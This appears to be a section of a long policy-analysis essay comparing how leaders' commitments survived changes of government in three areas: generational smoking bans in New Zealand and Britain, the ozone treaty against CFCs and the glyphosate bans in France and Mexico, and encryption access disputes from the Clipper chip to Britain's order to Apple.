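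- **Advertising.** The wider ban on advertising and sponsorship needs a date set in regulations, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains. The government says it intends 1 June 2027.
- **Flavours, packaging, shop displays and smoke-free places.** The government has finished its consultations but has not announced decisions.

The industry has most to gain from lobbying on the last group, because a minister can weaken these rules, or never make them, without asking Parliament to change the Act. The group includes rules on vape flavours, the issue on which Donald Trump retreated in 2019. Companies have already turned their attention to these rules. Five weeks after the Act passed, the head of Philip Morris International's British and Irish business called it "a step forward" in *The crucial next stage of the Tobacco and Vapes Act* (Nixon, 2026), an article in a magazine for civil servants.

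### Why the outcomes differed

The policy was popular in both countries, so public opinion does not explain the different outcomes. The Examination cites a New Zealand survey in which 78% supported raising the minimum age every year, and a YouGov poll that found support in Britain. As with the American polls on vaping, these figures don't show how many people would change their vote over the issue. New Zealand's coalition could repeal a popular law partly because few voters were likely to choose a government over it.

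Lobbying alone does not explain why New Zealand repealed the ban and Britain enacted it. The industry opposed the ban with similar arguments in both countries, but succeeded only in New Zealand, where the incoming government was already open to them.

Support from both main parties is a better explanation. When Britain changed government in 2024, the winning party had already promised the ban. In New Zealand, National and ACT had voted against the Act, and New Zealand First's manifesto called for repeal. The legal form of each commitment mattered less than which parties took power. New Zealand's ban was repealed within months of the election even though it was already law, while Britain's bill had lapsed and the new government revived it.

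The Otago researchers suggest that a deal between Labour and National in 2022 or 2023 might have saved at least the nicotine limit, which Reti supported. That is possible, but National would still have needed two partners who wanted to remove the limit, and Reti, who became health minister, defended the repeal.

Coalition bargaining therefore mattered too. In the repeal vote, National had 49 votes, ACT 11 and New Zealand First 8, so National needed both partners to outvote the other parties. It could give them something they wanted badly while giving up little itself, and it also gained tax revenue. Willis's claim that the partners insisted conveniently shifts the blame from National, but it fits the manifestos and the voting records. Sunak and Starmer both led single-party majorities, so they had no partner to satisfy.

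Timing also worked against New Zealand's Act. The election came ten months after it passed, and the coalition repealed it before the cut in shops was due. If the cut had taken effect, the 600 remaining shops would have had far less competition and a good reason to defend the law. Britain's ban will start eight months after Royal Assent, with no general election due in between. It is uncertain whether an earlier start would have saved New Zealand's Act, since the coalition had the votes to repeal it either way.

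Britain also chose a milder policy. It did not limit nicotine in cigarettes or cap the number of shops, so tobacco companies and retailers lose very little in the first few years. New Zealand's Act threatened most tobacco retailers with a quick loss of sales, and Save Our Stores centred its campaign on that threat. Two countries are too few to show how much of the difference came from the milder policy and how much from the politics, but the voting records and Willis's account support the political explanation more strongly.

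### The tests so far, and the next ones

| Policy | Survived the leader's term? | Survived a change of leader or party? | Applied in practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand's 2022 Act (Ardern) | Yes | Survived Ardern's Labour successor, but not the change of party | No, none of the three main measures started |
| New Zealand's repeal (Luxon) | Yes so far | Not yet tested | Yes |
| Britain's generational ban (Sunak) | Only as a promise, because the bill lapsed | Yes, under Starmer and Burnham | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

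New Zealand's smoke-free generation ban could still return. In August 2026 Labour promised to restore it and to reverse a tax cut on heated tobacco, according to Health Coalition Aotearoa, which campaigns for such measures (*Election 2026*, 2026). The governing coalition then won 65 seats in the election, one short of a majority (The Jerusalem Post, *New Zealand election final results leave Luxon's coalition one seat short*). The prime minister, Christopher Luxon, now needs the support of the centrist Opportunity Party to stay in office (Reuters, *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count*, 2026). If he gets it, Labour will have to wait at least until the next election to restore the ban, unless Opportunity makes the ban one of its own demands.

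In Britain, the threat to the ban comes from Reform UK, which had no part in either bill. Its leader, Nigel Farage, promised in March 2026 to repeal the ban, arguing that it would burden shops and feed the illicit trade, according to Asian Trader's *Reform UK would scrap generational smoking ban, Farage says* (2026). LabourList's opinion article *Labour will be the Government that finally ended smoking* (2026) expresses doubt that a Reform government would remove a popular law that protects children.

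New Zealand's coalition did that within about three months of taking office. By Britain's next general election, due by August 2029, its ban will have been in force for longer, but it may not have gained many defenders. The only adults it covers will be aged 18 to 20. Shops will have spent little on complying, since they only have to put up a new sign and check a different date. The people who benefit most will be those who never started smoking, and few of them will know that the law was the reason.

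## Chemicals: the ozone treaty held and the promised glyphosate bans did not

Every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and it has outlasted every leader who signed it. The presidents of France and Mexico each promised to ban the weedkiller glyphosate by a set date, but let most farmers keep using it when that date came.

### Reagan overrules his critics in the cabinet

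The treaty's main targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, expand insulating foam and clean circuit boards. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine turns ozone, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, into ordinary oxygen. Because chlorine is a catalyst, a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

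The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and in 1980 its Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to regulate other uses. Ronald Reagan's administration showed little support for the proposal, and new studies in the early 1980s predicted less damage to the ozone layer than earlier ones had. In May 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica that nobody had predicted.

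Treaty talks began in December 1986. The State Department and the EPA wanted to cut CFCs by 20%, then by a further 30%. Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, led officials who opposed the second cut and questioned the science, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan, Climate Hero* (2024), which draws on declassified papers. George Shultz, the secretary of state, pressed for a quick decision by the president. His department warned that if the talks failed, the courts would probably force the EPA to impose cuts on American companies alone. Blocking the treaty might therefore have left American industry worse off than signing it.

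In May 1987 Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, which had started out sceptical, estimated that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths and bring benefits about 100 times the costs. The further 30% cut would save only another 78,700 lives, but the council thought it was probably worth the cost too. Hodel's side was also losing the argument in the newspapers. Voices & Visions' *Ozone Diplomacy in the Reagan Administration* recounts that journalists had reported that he preferred hats and sunglasses to regulation, and that cartoonists mocked his "Ray-Ban" plan.

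On 18 June, Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." Six days later he initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA supported.

Nobody knows exactly what persuaded Reagan. The National Security Archive points to Shultz's interventions, the economists' study and the Iran-Contra scandal, which had weakened the conservatives around the president. Reagan had also had skin cancers removed in 1985 and 1987. Lee Thomas, who ran the EPA, told TIME that Reagan supported environmental issues, especially once it was clear that alternatives had business support and a market. The White House did not publicise the decision, so Reagan's change of position became public only when negotiators adopted the treaty on 16 September.

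### Thatcher's government changes sides

Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, names Britain and France as the CFC-producing countries most reluctant to agree to the treaty. In a parliamentary debate in July 1988 (Hansard, 1988), the British environment minister Colin Moynihan denied that Britain had wanted smaller cuts than its European partners did, but confirmed that it had argued for 90% ratification before the treaty took effect. An opposition MP, Allan Roberts, said this would have given the Soviet Union a veto. Moynihan also wanted any cuts beyond the legal minimum to be voluntary.

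Less than three months later, on 3 October, the government said that worldwide CFC emissions had to fall by at least 85%, according to Hansard (1988). The scientific evidence had strengthened. In June the government's expert group had called it virtually certain that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole.

There were political reasons too. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, was consciously looking for new issues in 1988, according to the commentary in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *MT's private files for 1988*. That November her environment secretary, Nicholas Ridley, wrote to her about holding an international conference on CFCs. The aim was to gain credit for environmental leadership, according to the archive's summary of his note in the foundation's *Environmental Affairs* (2016).

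Britain's partners then went further than Britain had planned. Days before the conference opened in March 1989, environment ministers from the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, met in Brussels expecting to agree on an 85% cut. They instead agreed to eliminate the main CFCs by the end of the century. The British minister, Lord Caithness, called this "a quantum leap forward", according to the Los Angeles Times' *W. Europeans to Ban Gases Destroying Ozone Layer*. According to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's summary of a private note to Thatcher, Caithness had been "ambushed".

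Thatcher nevertheless adopted the stricter goal. At the London conference she called for higher targets and shorter deadlines, and 20 countries said they would join the treaty. At a second London conference, in June 1990, the treaty's members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, with cuts of 50% by 1995 and 85% by 1997, according to Hansard (1990). By then Britain had halved its own use, ten years ahead of the original schedule. This cut was easier than it sounds, because aerosols had made up more than 60% of British use and their makers had already promised to stop using CFCs in non-essential products by the end of 1989.

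### How the treaty protected itself

The first version of the treaty was modest. It required rich countries to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs by 1999, and it froze halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Four features made the treaty hard to undo and easy to tighten.

The treaty restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. Without this rule, a country could have refused to join and taken over the business that members were giving up. The White House (1987) instructed American negotiators to seek trade restrictions so that no country could profit from staying out and American industry would not suffer from taking part. The rule also gave governments a reason to stay, because leaving would have exposed their own manufacturers to the same restrictions.

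Members also had to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after, in light of new science and technology. In 1987, this let governments that doubted the science accept modest cuts and wait for better evidence, while those that wanted deeper cuts had a fixed date for asking again. The evidence strengthened quickly, and the reviews led to faster phase-outs in 1990 and 1992.

If members try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adjust the timetable for chemicals the treaty already covers, including to speed up the cuts, and the new timetable binds every member without ratification. The cuts agreed in London on 29 June 1990 took effect on 7 March 1991, as the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) records. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that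 ratify it.

Reagan's negotiators wanted voting rules to protect the original cuts as well. Under their instructions, the 20% and 30% cuts would each happen automatically unless two-thirds of the members voted to stop them. Lobbyists usually need only to block a decision, but to stop these cuts they would have had to win over enough governments to reach that two-thirds majority.

The fourth feature, a fund for poorer countries, came in 1990. Industrialised countries used more than 80% of the world's CFCs, and developing countries objected to paying for a problem they had not caused. But their consumption was growing fast enough to ruin the treaty if they stayed out. The treaty already gave them extra time to comply, and the fund helped them pay for the switch away from CFCs. In *Speech to Ozone Layer Conference*, Thatcher said Britain would contribute at least $9 million, rising to $15 million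 if other major consumers joined.

### DuPont's change of side

The American company DuPont made nearly a quarter of the world's CFCs in the mid-1970s. In 1975 it promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment, but it campaigned against restrictions, and in 1980 it helped organise a lobby group of producers and users to resist the EPA's plans. In September 1986 it announced its support for international limits. In March 1988, days after a scientific panel found that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

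DuPont's managers credited the science for the 1988 decision, and one of them told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, give a more commercial explanation. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too many factories, and the main CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill and capital to make them. Customers would not pay these prices while cheap CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the important decision came in 1986, when managers understood the commercial advantages, and that the 1988 announcement only sped up the change.

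This account convincingly explains why DuPont stopped resisting, but commercial interest cannot explain the whole outcome. In the early 1980s, CFC profits were already low and DuPont had identified possible substitutes, but it stopped funding research on them because it expected no market for them. By 1986, the ozone hole had been discovered and strict American rules had become likely. Regulation was therefore in DuPont's interest partly because the company expected it anyway.

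European producers had similar long-term interests, but most resisted for longer. The French company Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. DuPont did not get everything it wanted. It had hoped for a transition of 20 to 30 years, and in 1987 it still argued that the science justified a limit on production but not an immediate reduction. Congress later taxed DuPont's windfall profits from CFCs and required an eventual end to HCFCs, the less harmful substitutes DuPont was relying on. Electronics companies, which bought the most profitable of its remaining CFCs, switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning their circuit boards altogether.

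Falkner rejects the idea that economic interests determined the result. He credits political leaders, scientists and campaigners as well, and describes the treaty as a second-best outcome for companies that had fought regulation for more than ten years. But he also finds that DuPont's 1988 announcement did more than the new science to make a complete phase-out seem possible. Public pressure and the threat of regulation led DuPont to change its position, and that change made the policy much harder to reverse. A company's motives, which people also question when AI companies ask for regulation, matter less here than whether it had investments that depended on the new rules. By 1991 DuPont had such investments and was urging the EPA to speed up the phase-out.

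### The rules outlast their sponsors

George H. W. Bush, who succeeded Reagan in January 1989, backed a complete phase-out by 2000 "provided that safe substitutes are available". In 1992 he brought the American deadline forward to the end of 1995. Bill Clinton's administration announced the full phase-out in November 1993, according to a list of documents in EPA's *Montreal Protocol*. In Britain, Thatcher resigned in November 1990. Within weeks, a minister in John Major's government told MPs that the government wanted to go even faster, according to Hansard (1990).

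Companies kept lobbying, but mostly about details. American producers and air-conditioning firms won permission to use HCFCs in large buildings until 2030. In 1993 carmakers pointed out that 140 million American cars still had air conditioning that needed CFCs, and that DuPont was about to stop making the chemicals ahead of the legal deadline. The government feared that voters would blame it for high repair bills, so it asked DuPont to continue production for another year. The request delayed DuPont's own plan but did not change the treaty's timetable.

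Thatcher later turned against climate policy, though she had praised the ozone treaty as a model for it. In her book *Statecraft*, published more than a decade after she left office, she wrote that plans to alter the climate gave "a marvellous excuse for worldwide, supra-national socialism". DeSmog's *Who Was Responsible For Thatcher's Climate Change U-Turn?* (2015) traces her new view to writings from free-market think tanks. By then the ozone rules did not depend on her support, because companies had closed or converted factories, European law applied the limits directly to individual producers, and other governments had good reason to hold Britain to them.

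### Macron's three-year promise

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Roundup, a weedkiller developed by Monsanto, which the German company Bayer bought in 2018. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as a probable cause of cancer in humans. The EU's food safety agency disagreed, and on 27 November 2017 EU governments renewed glyphosate's approval for five years. France voted against the renewal.

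Emmanuel Macron, who had become president that May, responded that France would ban glyphosate "as soon as alternatives have been found, and at the latest within three years". This made the ban depend on finding alternatives, but also set a deadline that applied whether or not anyone found them.

Some of Macron's supporters tried to write the deadline into a farming and food bill in May 2018. Barbara Pompili, who later became Macron's environment minister, and more than 40 other deputies signed one such proposal, *Amendement n° 1570* (Orphelin, Le Feur and colleagues, 2018). The National Assembly rejected it, along with a similar one from the deputy reporting on the bill for the sustainable development committee. The agriculture minister, Stéphane Travert, called Macron's goal "ambitious and pragmatic" and said research on alternatives was the way to reach it, according to Le Quotidien du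 Médecin's *Glyphosate, les amendements visant à graver dans la loi l'interdiction*. The next day Macron's spokesman, Benjamin Griveaux, insisted that "it will be done" even without a law, according to The Connexion's *No glyphosate in France by 2021 despite MPs' 'no' vote*.

The Assembly refused again in September to set a legal deadline for banning glyphosate. One proposal, *Amendement n° 902* (Batho, 2018), from the former environment minister Delphine Batho, would have banned it from May 2021, with exemptions until May 2023 for uses that were hard to replace. This answered the objection that some farmers had no alternative. The government opposed legal deadlines in general and preferred a task force, research and a parliamentary inquiry. Without a legal deadline, it was free to miss its promised date, so farmers had little reason to buy weeding machinery.

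The farmers' case against a ban was strong for some kinds of farming. The FNSEA, France's largest farmers' union, demanded no ban without a solution. Mechanical weeding takes more labour and fuel than spraying, and it is difficult in steep vineyards. Some farmers also use glyphosate to avoid ploughing, because unploughed soil erodes less. A French ban would have raised their costs while competitors elsewhere in the EU could still use glyphosate.

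Macron had accepted much of this argument by January 2019, when he told a public meeting that France would not be completely free of glyphosate within three years and that a total ban would destroy some sectors. In December 2020, shortly after the deadline passed, he admitted in an interview that he had not kept the promise and called the outcome a collective failure.

France did tighten its rules. Household gardeners lost access to glyphosate in 2019. In October 2020 the national food safety agency, Anses, banned it where farmers already had a practical non-chemical alternative, such as between the rows in most vineyards, and cut the maximum yearly dose for the remaining main farm uses by at least 60%. These limits achieved part of what Macron had promised. They came closer to his pledge to ban glyphosate once alternatives were found than to his three-year deadline for a full ban.

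France voted against a five-year renewal of the EU's approval of glyphosate in 2017, but abstained in 2023 on a proposal to renew it for ten years. The French government objected that the new proposal did not limit glyphosate to uses without an alternative. Neither supporters nor opponents reached the required majority, so the decision passed to the European Commission, which approved the ten-year renewal.

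### Mexico's decree and its trading partner

Mexico's president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, used a stronger instrument, a decree published on 31 December 2020. It ordered the phase-out of glyphosate, and of genetically modified corn for human consumption, by January 2024. The two are connected because farmers often grow corn engineered to survive glyphosate.

Bayer and the lobby group CropLife America had been working closely with American trade officials to make Mexico drop the plan, according to emails that an environmental group obtained through a freedom of information request (Gillam, *Revealed*, 2021). Common Dreams' *Emails Reveal US Officials Joined Agrochemical Giant Bayer* (2021) reports that Thailand's government gave up a planned glyphosate ban in 2019 after American warnings about trade. In 2022 Bayer also won a Mexican court order against applying the decree.

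American corn growers had at least as much at stake, since Mexico bought $4.792 billion worth of their corn in 2022, according to Haynes Boone's *US-Mexico GMO Corn Dispute Could Endanger the USMCA*. Joe Biden's officials threatened action under the North American trade agreement and gave Mexico until 14 February 2023 to explain the science behind the bans. That month López Obrador issued a softer decree, as Farm Policy News' *Mexico Softens Stance on GMO Import Ban* (2023) reported. The decree moved the glyphosate deadline to 31 March 2024 and made the ban conditional on alternatives being available.

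Five days before that deadline, the government postponed the ban until further notice. The ministries of economy and agriculture said that nothing could yet replace glyphosate and that food security came first. Farm groups had warned that production of some crops could fall by 40%, according to Agroberichten Buitenland's *Delay of Mexican ban on glyphosate* (2024). Mexico News Daily's *Mexico postpones glyphosate ban citing lack of available alternatives* reported that alternatives such as tillage cost up to 6,000 pesos a hectare.

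American pressure almost certainly helped soften the corn policy in 2023, since the threats, the deadline and the retreat followed one another within weeks. There is less evidence that it caused the 2024 postponement. The emails show that Bayer and American officials wanted that result, but Mexican farmers wanted it too, and a general election was about ten weeks away. The lack of a substitute may have been both a real problem and a convenient reason to give for the delay.

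### Substitutes, costs and legal form

| Policy | Survived the leader's term? | Survived a change of leader or party? | Applied in practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American support for CFC cuts (Reagan) | Yes | Yes, and Bush and Clinton moved faster | Yes |
| British support for deep CFC cuts (Thatcher) | Yes | Yes, and Major's government wanted to move faster | Yes, ahead of schedule |
| France's glyphosate ban (Macron) | No, he gave up the deadline | Not tested | In part, through limits on uses and doses |
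| Mexico's glyphosate ban (López Obrador) | No, postponed in 2024 | Not tested, because he postponed it before leaving office | No |

Companies had no ready replacement for some CFCs in 1987, although substitutes are the most obvious difference between the CFC and glyphosate cases. Electronics firms said that CFC-113, the solvent they used to clean circuit boards, was essential, and chemical companies warned it would be especially hard to replace. Once the electronics firms believed the phase-out was coming, they found other methods themselves. "The writing was on the wall," one environmental manager told Maxwell and Briscoe. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. A claim that no substitute exists may therefore partly reflect doubt that a ban will ever arrive.

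That lesson applies only partly to glyphosate. Its main alternatives are extra work, such as ploughing and mechanical weeding, rather than new products, and farmers have to pay for it every year. Research might make that work cheaper, but a firm deadline cannot remove the cost. Bush's support for ending CFCs by 2000 carried the same condition about substitutes as Mexico's 2023 decree and the first half of Macron's promise. The condition therefore did not make a policy fail by itself, but governments used it as an escape clause where the alternatives remained expensive.

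The producers' commercial interests also differed. Fewer than six large companies dominated the CFC business, and they expected to sell the replacements too. CFCs brought in only 2% of DuPont's revenue in 1987. Glyphosate has been out of patent since 2000, so many manufacturers sell it cheaply, and Bayer also sells seeds for crops designed to tolerate it. Bayer had no more profitable replacement that a ban would help it sell, so it had no reason to follow DuPont in supporting one.

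The cost of replacing CFCs was spread thinly because the gas made up a small share of the price of a refrigerator or car. Delays went to those who faced larger costs, such as carmakers with old air conditioners to service. Nearly all the cost of a glyphosate ban would have fallen on farmers, who have powerful organisations and can work out their losses per hectare. The people who might have avoided illness had no way of knowing who they were, and scientists disagreed about whether a ban would have prevented any illness.

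Legal form mattered too, although it was partly a result of these other differences. Macron had only made a statement, which he could abandon without a vote. López Obrador's decree had legal force, but he could loosen it with another decree. The ozone treaty had trade penalties, a timetable and eventually almost 200 members, and the US Congress also wrote limits into the Clean Air Act in 1990. Governments could agree to such a strong treaty partly because the largest producer had stopped fighting it. A French law with exemptions, like the one Batho proposed, would not have made weeding cheaper, but to change it Macron's government would have had to ask Parliament openly.

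## Encryption: Clinton's retreat and Britain's orders to Apple

Police and intelligence agencies lobby over encryption as persistently as companies do, and they do so from inside the government. Bill Clinton's administration tried for six years to preserve official access to encrypted communications and gave up in 1999. Britain ordered Apple to preserve such access in January 2025. It reportedly withdrew the order after American objections, and reportedly issued a narrower one that September.

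Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. A company that keeps its customers' keys can unscramble their data when a court tells it to. With end-to-end encryption, only the users' devices hold the keys, so the company has nothing readable to hand over. Police and intelligence agencies want companies to preserve lawful access, which is the agencies' ability to get readable data once they have legal authority, usually a warrant. Critics call any such arrangement a backdoor, because a thief or a hostile government might find and use it too.

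### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt telephone calls. Officials feared criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, therefore hurriedly designed a chip that encrypted calls but let the police decrypt them, as Blaze recounts in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). The government persuaded AT&T to use this "Clipper chip", partly by agreeing to buy many of the devices. Clinton approved the plan on 16 April 1993, less than three months after taking office.

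Under the plan's key escrow system, two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's unique, permanent key. During a call, the chip would send a short block of data containing its serial number and an encrypted copy of the key for that call. Police with a court order would record the call, read the serial number and take it to both agencies. The two halves together would decrypt the key for the call, which would then decrypt the conversation, according to the White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993).

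Companies did not have to use the chip, but the government could push them towards it, mainly through export controls. American law put encryption in the same category as rocket launchers, and the State Department usually refused to license exports with keys longer than 40 bits. Critics said it chose that limit because the NSA could break such keys. Clipper's 80-bit keys were about a trillion (2⁴⁰) times harder to guess, yet the White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) announced that companies could export Clipper products to most countries. Many companies could not afford to make separate versions for home and abroad, so the controls also weakened the encryption they sold to Americans.

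Only two of the 320 public comments on the plan were favourable, according to Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?* Twenty-six computer companies, including Apple, IBM and AT&T itself, criticised it through their trade association. They worried about the cost of the chips, which only one supplier could sell, and about whether the government would later make them compulsory. Civil liberties groups objected to the government holding the keys at all, and one petition gathered more than 50,000 signatures. By March 1994, 80% of Americans opposed the chip in a CNN/Time poll. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston worked for a group that was opposing new access proposals in 2015, but these figures do not depend on their opinion.

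Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the chip in 1994. The receiving chip used only a 16-bit check to verify the block of data meant for the police, so a computer could try up to 65,536 fake blocks until the chip accepted one. The user would then have strong encryption that the police could not break. The New York Times put the story at the top of its front page.

The federal standards institute, NIST, replied for the government in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that this search took 28 minutes, too long for setting up a phone call. It added that anyone trying to avoid the police would probably use a different device. This was a fair technical answer, but the second point conceded one of the critics' main objections, that criminals would not use the chip.

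Kehl and colleagues call the flaw the "final death blow". Blaze himself thinks the plan would have failed anyway, because software was making encryption almost free while Clipper required expensive hardware. His explanation is more convincing, since AT&T was the only company that made a full product based on the system.

The chip's opponents also won a more durable victory in 1994. When Congress passed a law requiring telephone companies to keep their networks open to wiretaps, privacy groups secured a clause on encryption that is still in force. Under that clause, a carrier does not have to decrypt a customer's messages unless the carrier supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it.

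### From key escrow to open exports

The administration tried again in 1995 and 1996 with plans for government-certified private companies to hold the keys. Software makers that accepted this could export stronger products. Opponents called the plans Clipper II and Clipper III. American officials also asked other governments to support key escrow, but in 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse it. The European Commission said escrow would threaten privacy and growth and probably would not work. Without those governments' support, customers who disliked escrow could buy encryption made elsewhere.

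Meanwhile, the Clinton administration loosened export controls on encryption in stages. In 1996 Clinton signed an executive order that moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list. In September 1998 Vice President Al Gore announced that companies could export strong encryption for finance, medicine and online commerce, but he still supported police access to criminals' messages, according to the White House's *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999).

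The main change came a year later, on 16 September 1999. According to the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (1999), companies could now export encryption of any strength to non-government customers after a technical review, except in seven countries that the United States considered sponsors of terrorism. The detailed rules, which followed in January 2000, also let companies sell widely available retail products to foreign governments, according to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations*.

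Attorney General Janet Reno had warned Congress about criminals' use of encryption as recently as July 1999. An article circulated by the mailing list Information Security News discussed why she had changed her mind. The House was about to vote on relaxing the rules, but according to the article this was probably not the whole reason, because senators could have blocked the bill and Clinton had threatened to veto it. The article also discussed Gore's presidential ambitions as a possible reason. Gore was in Silicon Valley around the time of the announcement.

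Money probably mattered more than any single vote. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute projected that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. The wide range shows how rough the estimate was, but companies could also point to real foreign competitors. Strong encryption was already available abroad by then, so the controls the agencies were defending achieved less each year.

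### How far Clinton's retreat has lasted

Policy feedback helps explain why no later president has restored the old export limits. Online banks, shops and medical records came to depend on strong encryption, so bringing back the limits would now hurt many industries besides software.

The retreat also seemed to hinder the police little at first. According to official figures that Blaze cites, investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and it did not stop them in any of the six. He explains that they could usually get the data from a computer at one end of the conversation. But these figures leave out locked phones that police had seized, and they predate September 2014, when Apple announced that it would encrypt iPhones by default. Google soon made a similar announcement.

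The dispute then resumed. The FBI's director, James Comey, wanted Congress to make companies keep a way to access encrypted data, and InsideSources reported that the bureau was lobbying lawmakers for this by June 2015. That month the House voted overwhelmingly to deny funding for any attempt to require backdoors, according to Slate's *The Lessons of the Crypto Wars* (2015). In October, Comey told a Senate committee that Barack Obama's administration had decided not to seek legislation for the time being.

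Obama's decision was only a statement, and it did not cover court action. In February 2016 the Justice Department used a 1789 law to obtain a court order requiring Apple to write software to help unlock the iPhone of Syed Farook, one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Apple fought the order. The department dropped the case in March after someone else found a way into the phone, so no higher court decided whether the government could make such a demand.

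In June 2020, during Donald Trump's presidency, senators introduced a bill that could have compelled companies to break their own encryption, but it never passed. *What are the Crypto Wars?* (2021), from the free-market think tank R Street, argues that the American debate had never really ended.

Clinton's export policy has therefore lasted much better than any settlement on access. Congress has neither required nor banned backdoors in phones and messaging services. The Security and Freedom Through Encryption Act, a bill from the late 1990s, would have protected Americans' right to use strong encryption, but it did not become law.

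### The order to Apple

Britain already has the kind of law that American agencies failed to get. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which Parliament passed under a Conservative government, the home secretary can give a company a "technical capability notice". The notice can require the company to change its services so that the company can provide readable data when officials have a warrant. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, but Parliament does not vote on it. The company is not allowed to reveal the notice, even to the US Congress, according to FIPR (2025), a British think tank on information policy.

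In January 2025 Keir Starmer's Labour government served a notice on Apple, which the Washington Post revealed on 7 February. Apple normally keeps the encryption keys to much of what customers store on iCloud, its online storage service, including phone backups. An optional feature called Advanced Data Protection keeps most of those keys only on customers' devices.

Apple withdrew the feature for new users in Britain later that month rather than build a way in, but kept offering it elsewhere. This did not satisfy the order as reported, which covered users anywhere in the world. Computer Weekly reported from a court document that the order covered all data on iCloud, not only data under the stronger protection. The document was based on "assumed facts", which the court had told the two sides to agree on so that it could hear arguments in public, and which are not findings about what the order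 said.

### America changes Britain's mind, in part

Apple challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about British surveillance, but the stronger pressure seems to have come from Washington. Tulsi Gabbard, Trump's director of national intelligence, expressed "grave concern" and ordered a legal review, and Trump said the demand was like something one hears about China.

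On 20 July 2025 the Financial Times quoted a British technology official as saying that the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down" and that Vice-President JD Vance was very annoyed. On 19 August, Gabbard posted that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a backdoor to American citizens' data. In the 1990s, American officials urged other countries to adopt escrow.

Britain did not confirm the agreement, which did not hold for British users. On 1 October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, this time aimed at British users. Two senior British figures told the paper that the Americans were no longer pressing Britain to withdraw its order. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first case because circumstances had changed, according to *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, a timeline by Privacy International, a campaign group that is also suing.

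The timing and the officials' comments make American pressure the most likely cause of the retreat, although Apple's lawsuit may have contributed. Gabbard had spoken of Americans' data and civil liberties, so her government had less reason to object once the order reportedly spared Americans. British users had no foreign government acting for them. Apple told Computer Weekly, in *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*, that it was still "gravely disappointed" for its British customers.

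### Why the agencies keep coming back

The agencies' duties stay the same when an election replaces a president or a home secretary. The NSA was already discussing how to deal with the spread of encryption in 1992, before Clinton was elected. When Clipper failed, officials proposed private escrow and then renamed it "key recovery". The FBI asked for legislation in 2015 and went to court when it did not get it. In Britain, a Conservative government obtained the power and a Labour government used it on Apple.

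A failed attempt does an agency little harm. Its officials do not face voters, and they can wait for a new minister, a terrorist attack or a change in technology that makes the old proposal look more urgent. Ministers also rely on them for secret information about threats, and a minister who refuses a request may be blamed for the next attack. The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, concluded in 1996 that the public could debate encryption policy reasonably without classified information, which weakened the argument that outsiders should defer to better-informed officials.

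The agencies can persist in good faith, because they are responsible for catching terrorists and child abusers, and some evidence does become unreadable when companies give up their keys. They also do not all want the same thing. In 2025 Jeremy Fleming, a former head of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, argued that the agencies needed more openness to keep their "license to operate".

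Technology companies, like security agencies, outlast governments, and encryption is part of what they sell. With permanent lobbies on both sides, existing law matters a great deal. American agencies that want access to encrypted data have to get a bill through Congress, which their opponents need only block. British officials need to persuade only one minister and a judicial commissioner, so companies have to defeat every attempt.

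### What secrecy does to accountability

Breaking a public promise usually does a leader some harm, but nobody outside government could tell whether Britain had broken one in September 2025. The new order would have broken a promise to drop the demand altogether, but not a promise only to spare Americans. Ministers would not confirm that either order existed.

When a lawmaker raised the secret notice to Apple in 2026, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, declined to comment, citing national security and the practice of successive governments, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. Yet Britain had let Apple brief Vice-President Vance, the American attorney general and their staff, while forbidding it to discuss the details with Congress, according to a letter by two members of Congress quoted by the Investigatory Powers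 Tribunal (2026).

A freedom of information request also failed. In February 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office upheld the Home Office's refusal, under an exemption for security bodies, to say whether it held any information about a notice (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

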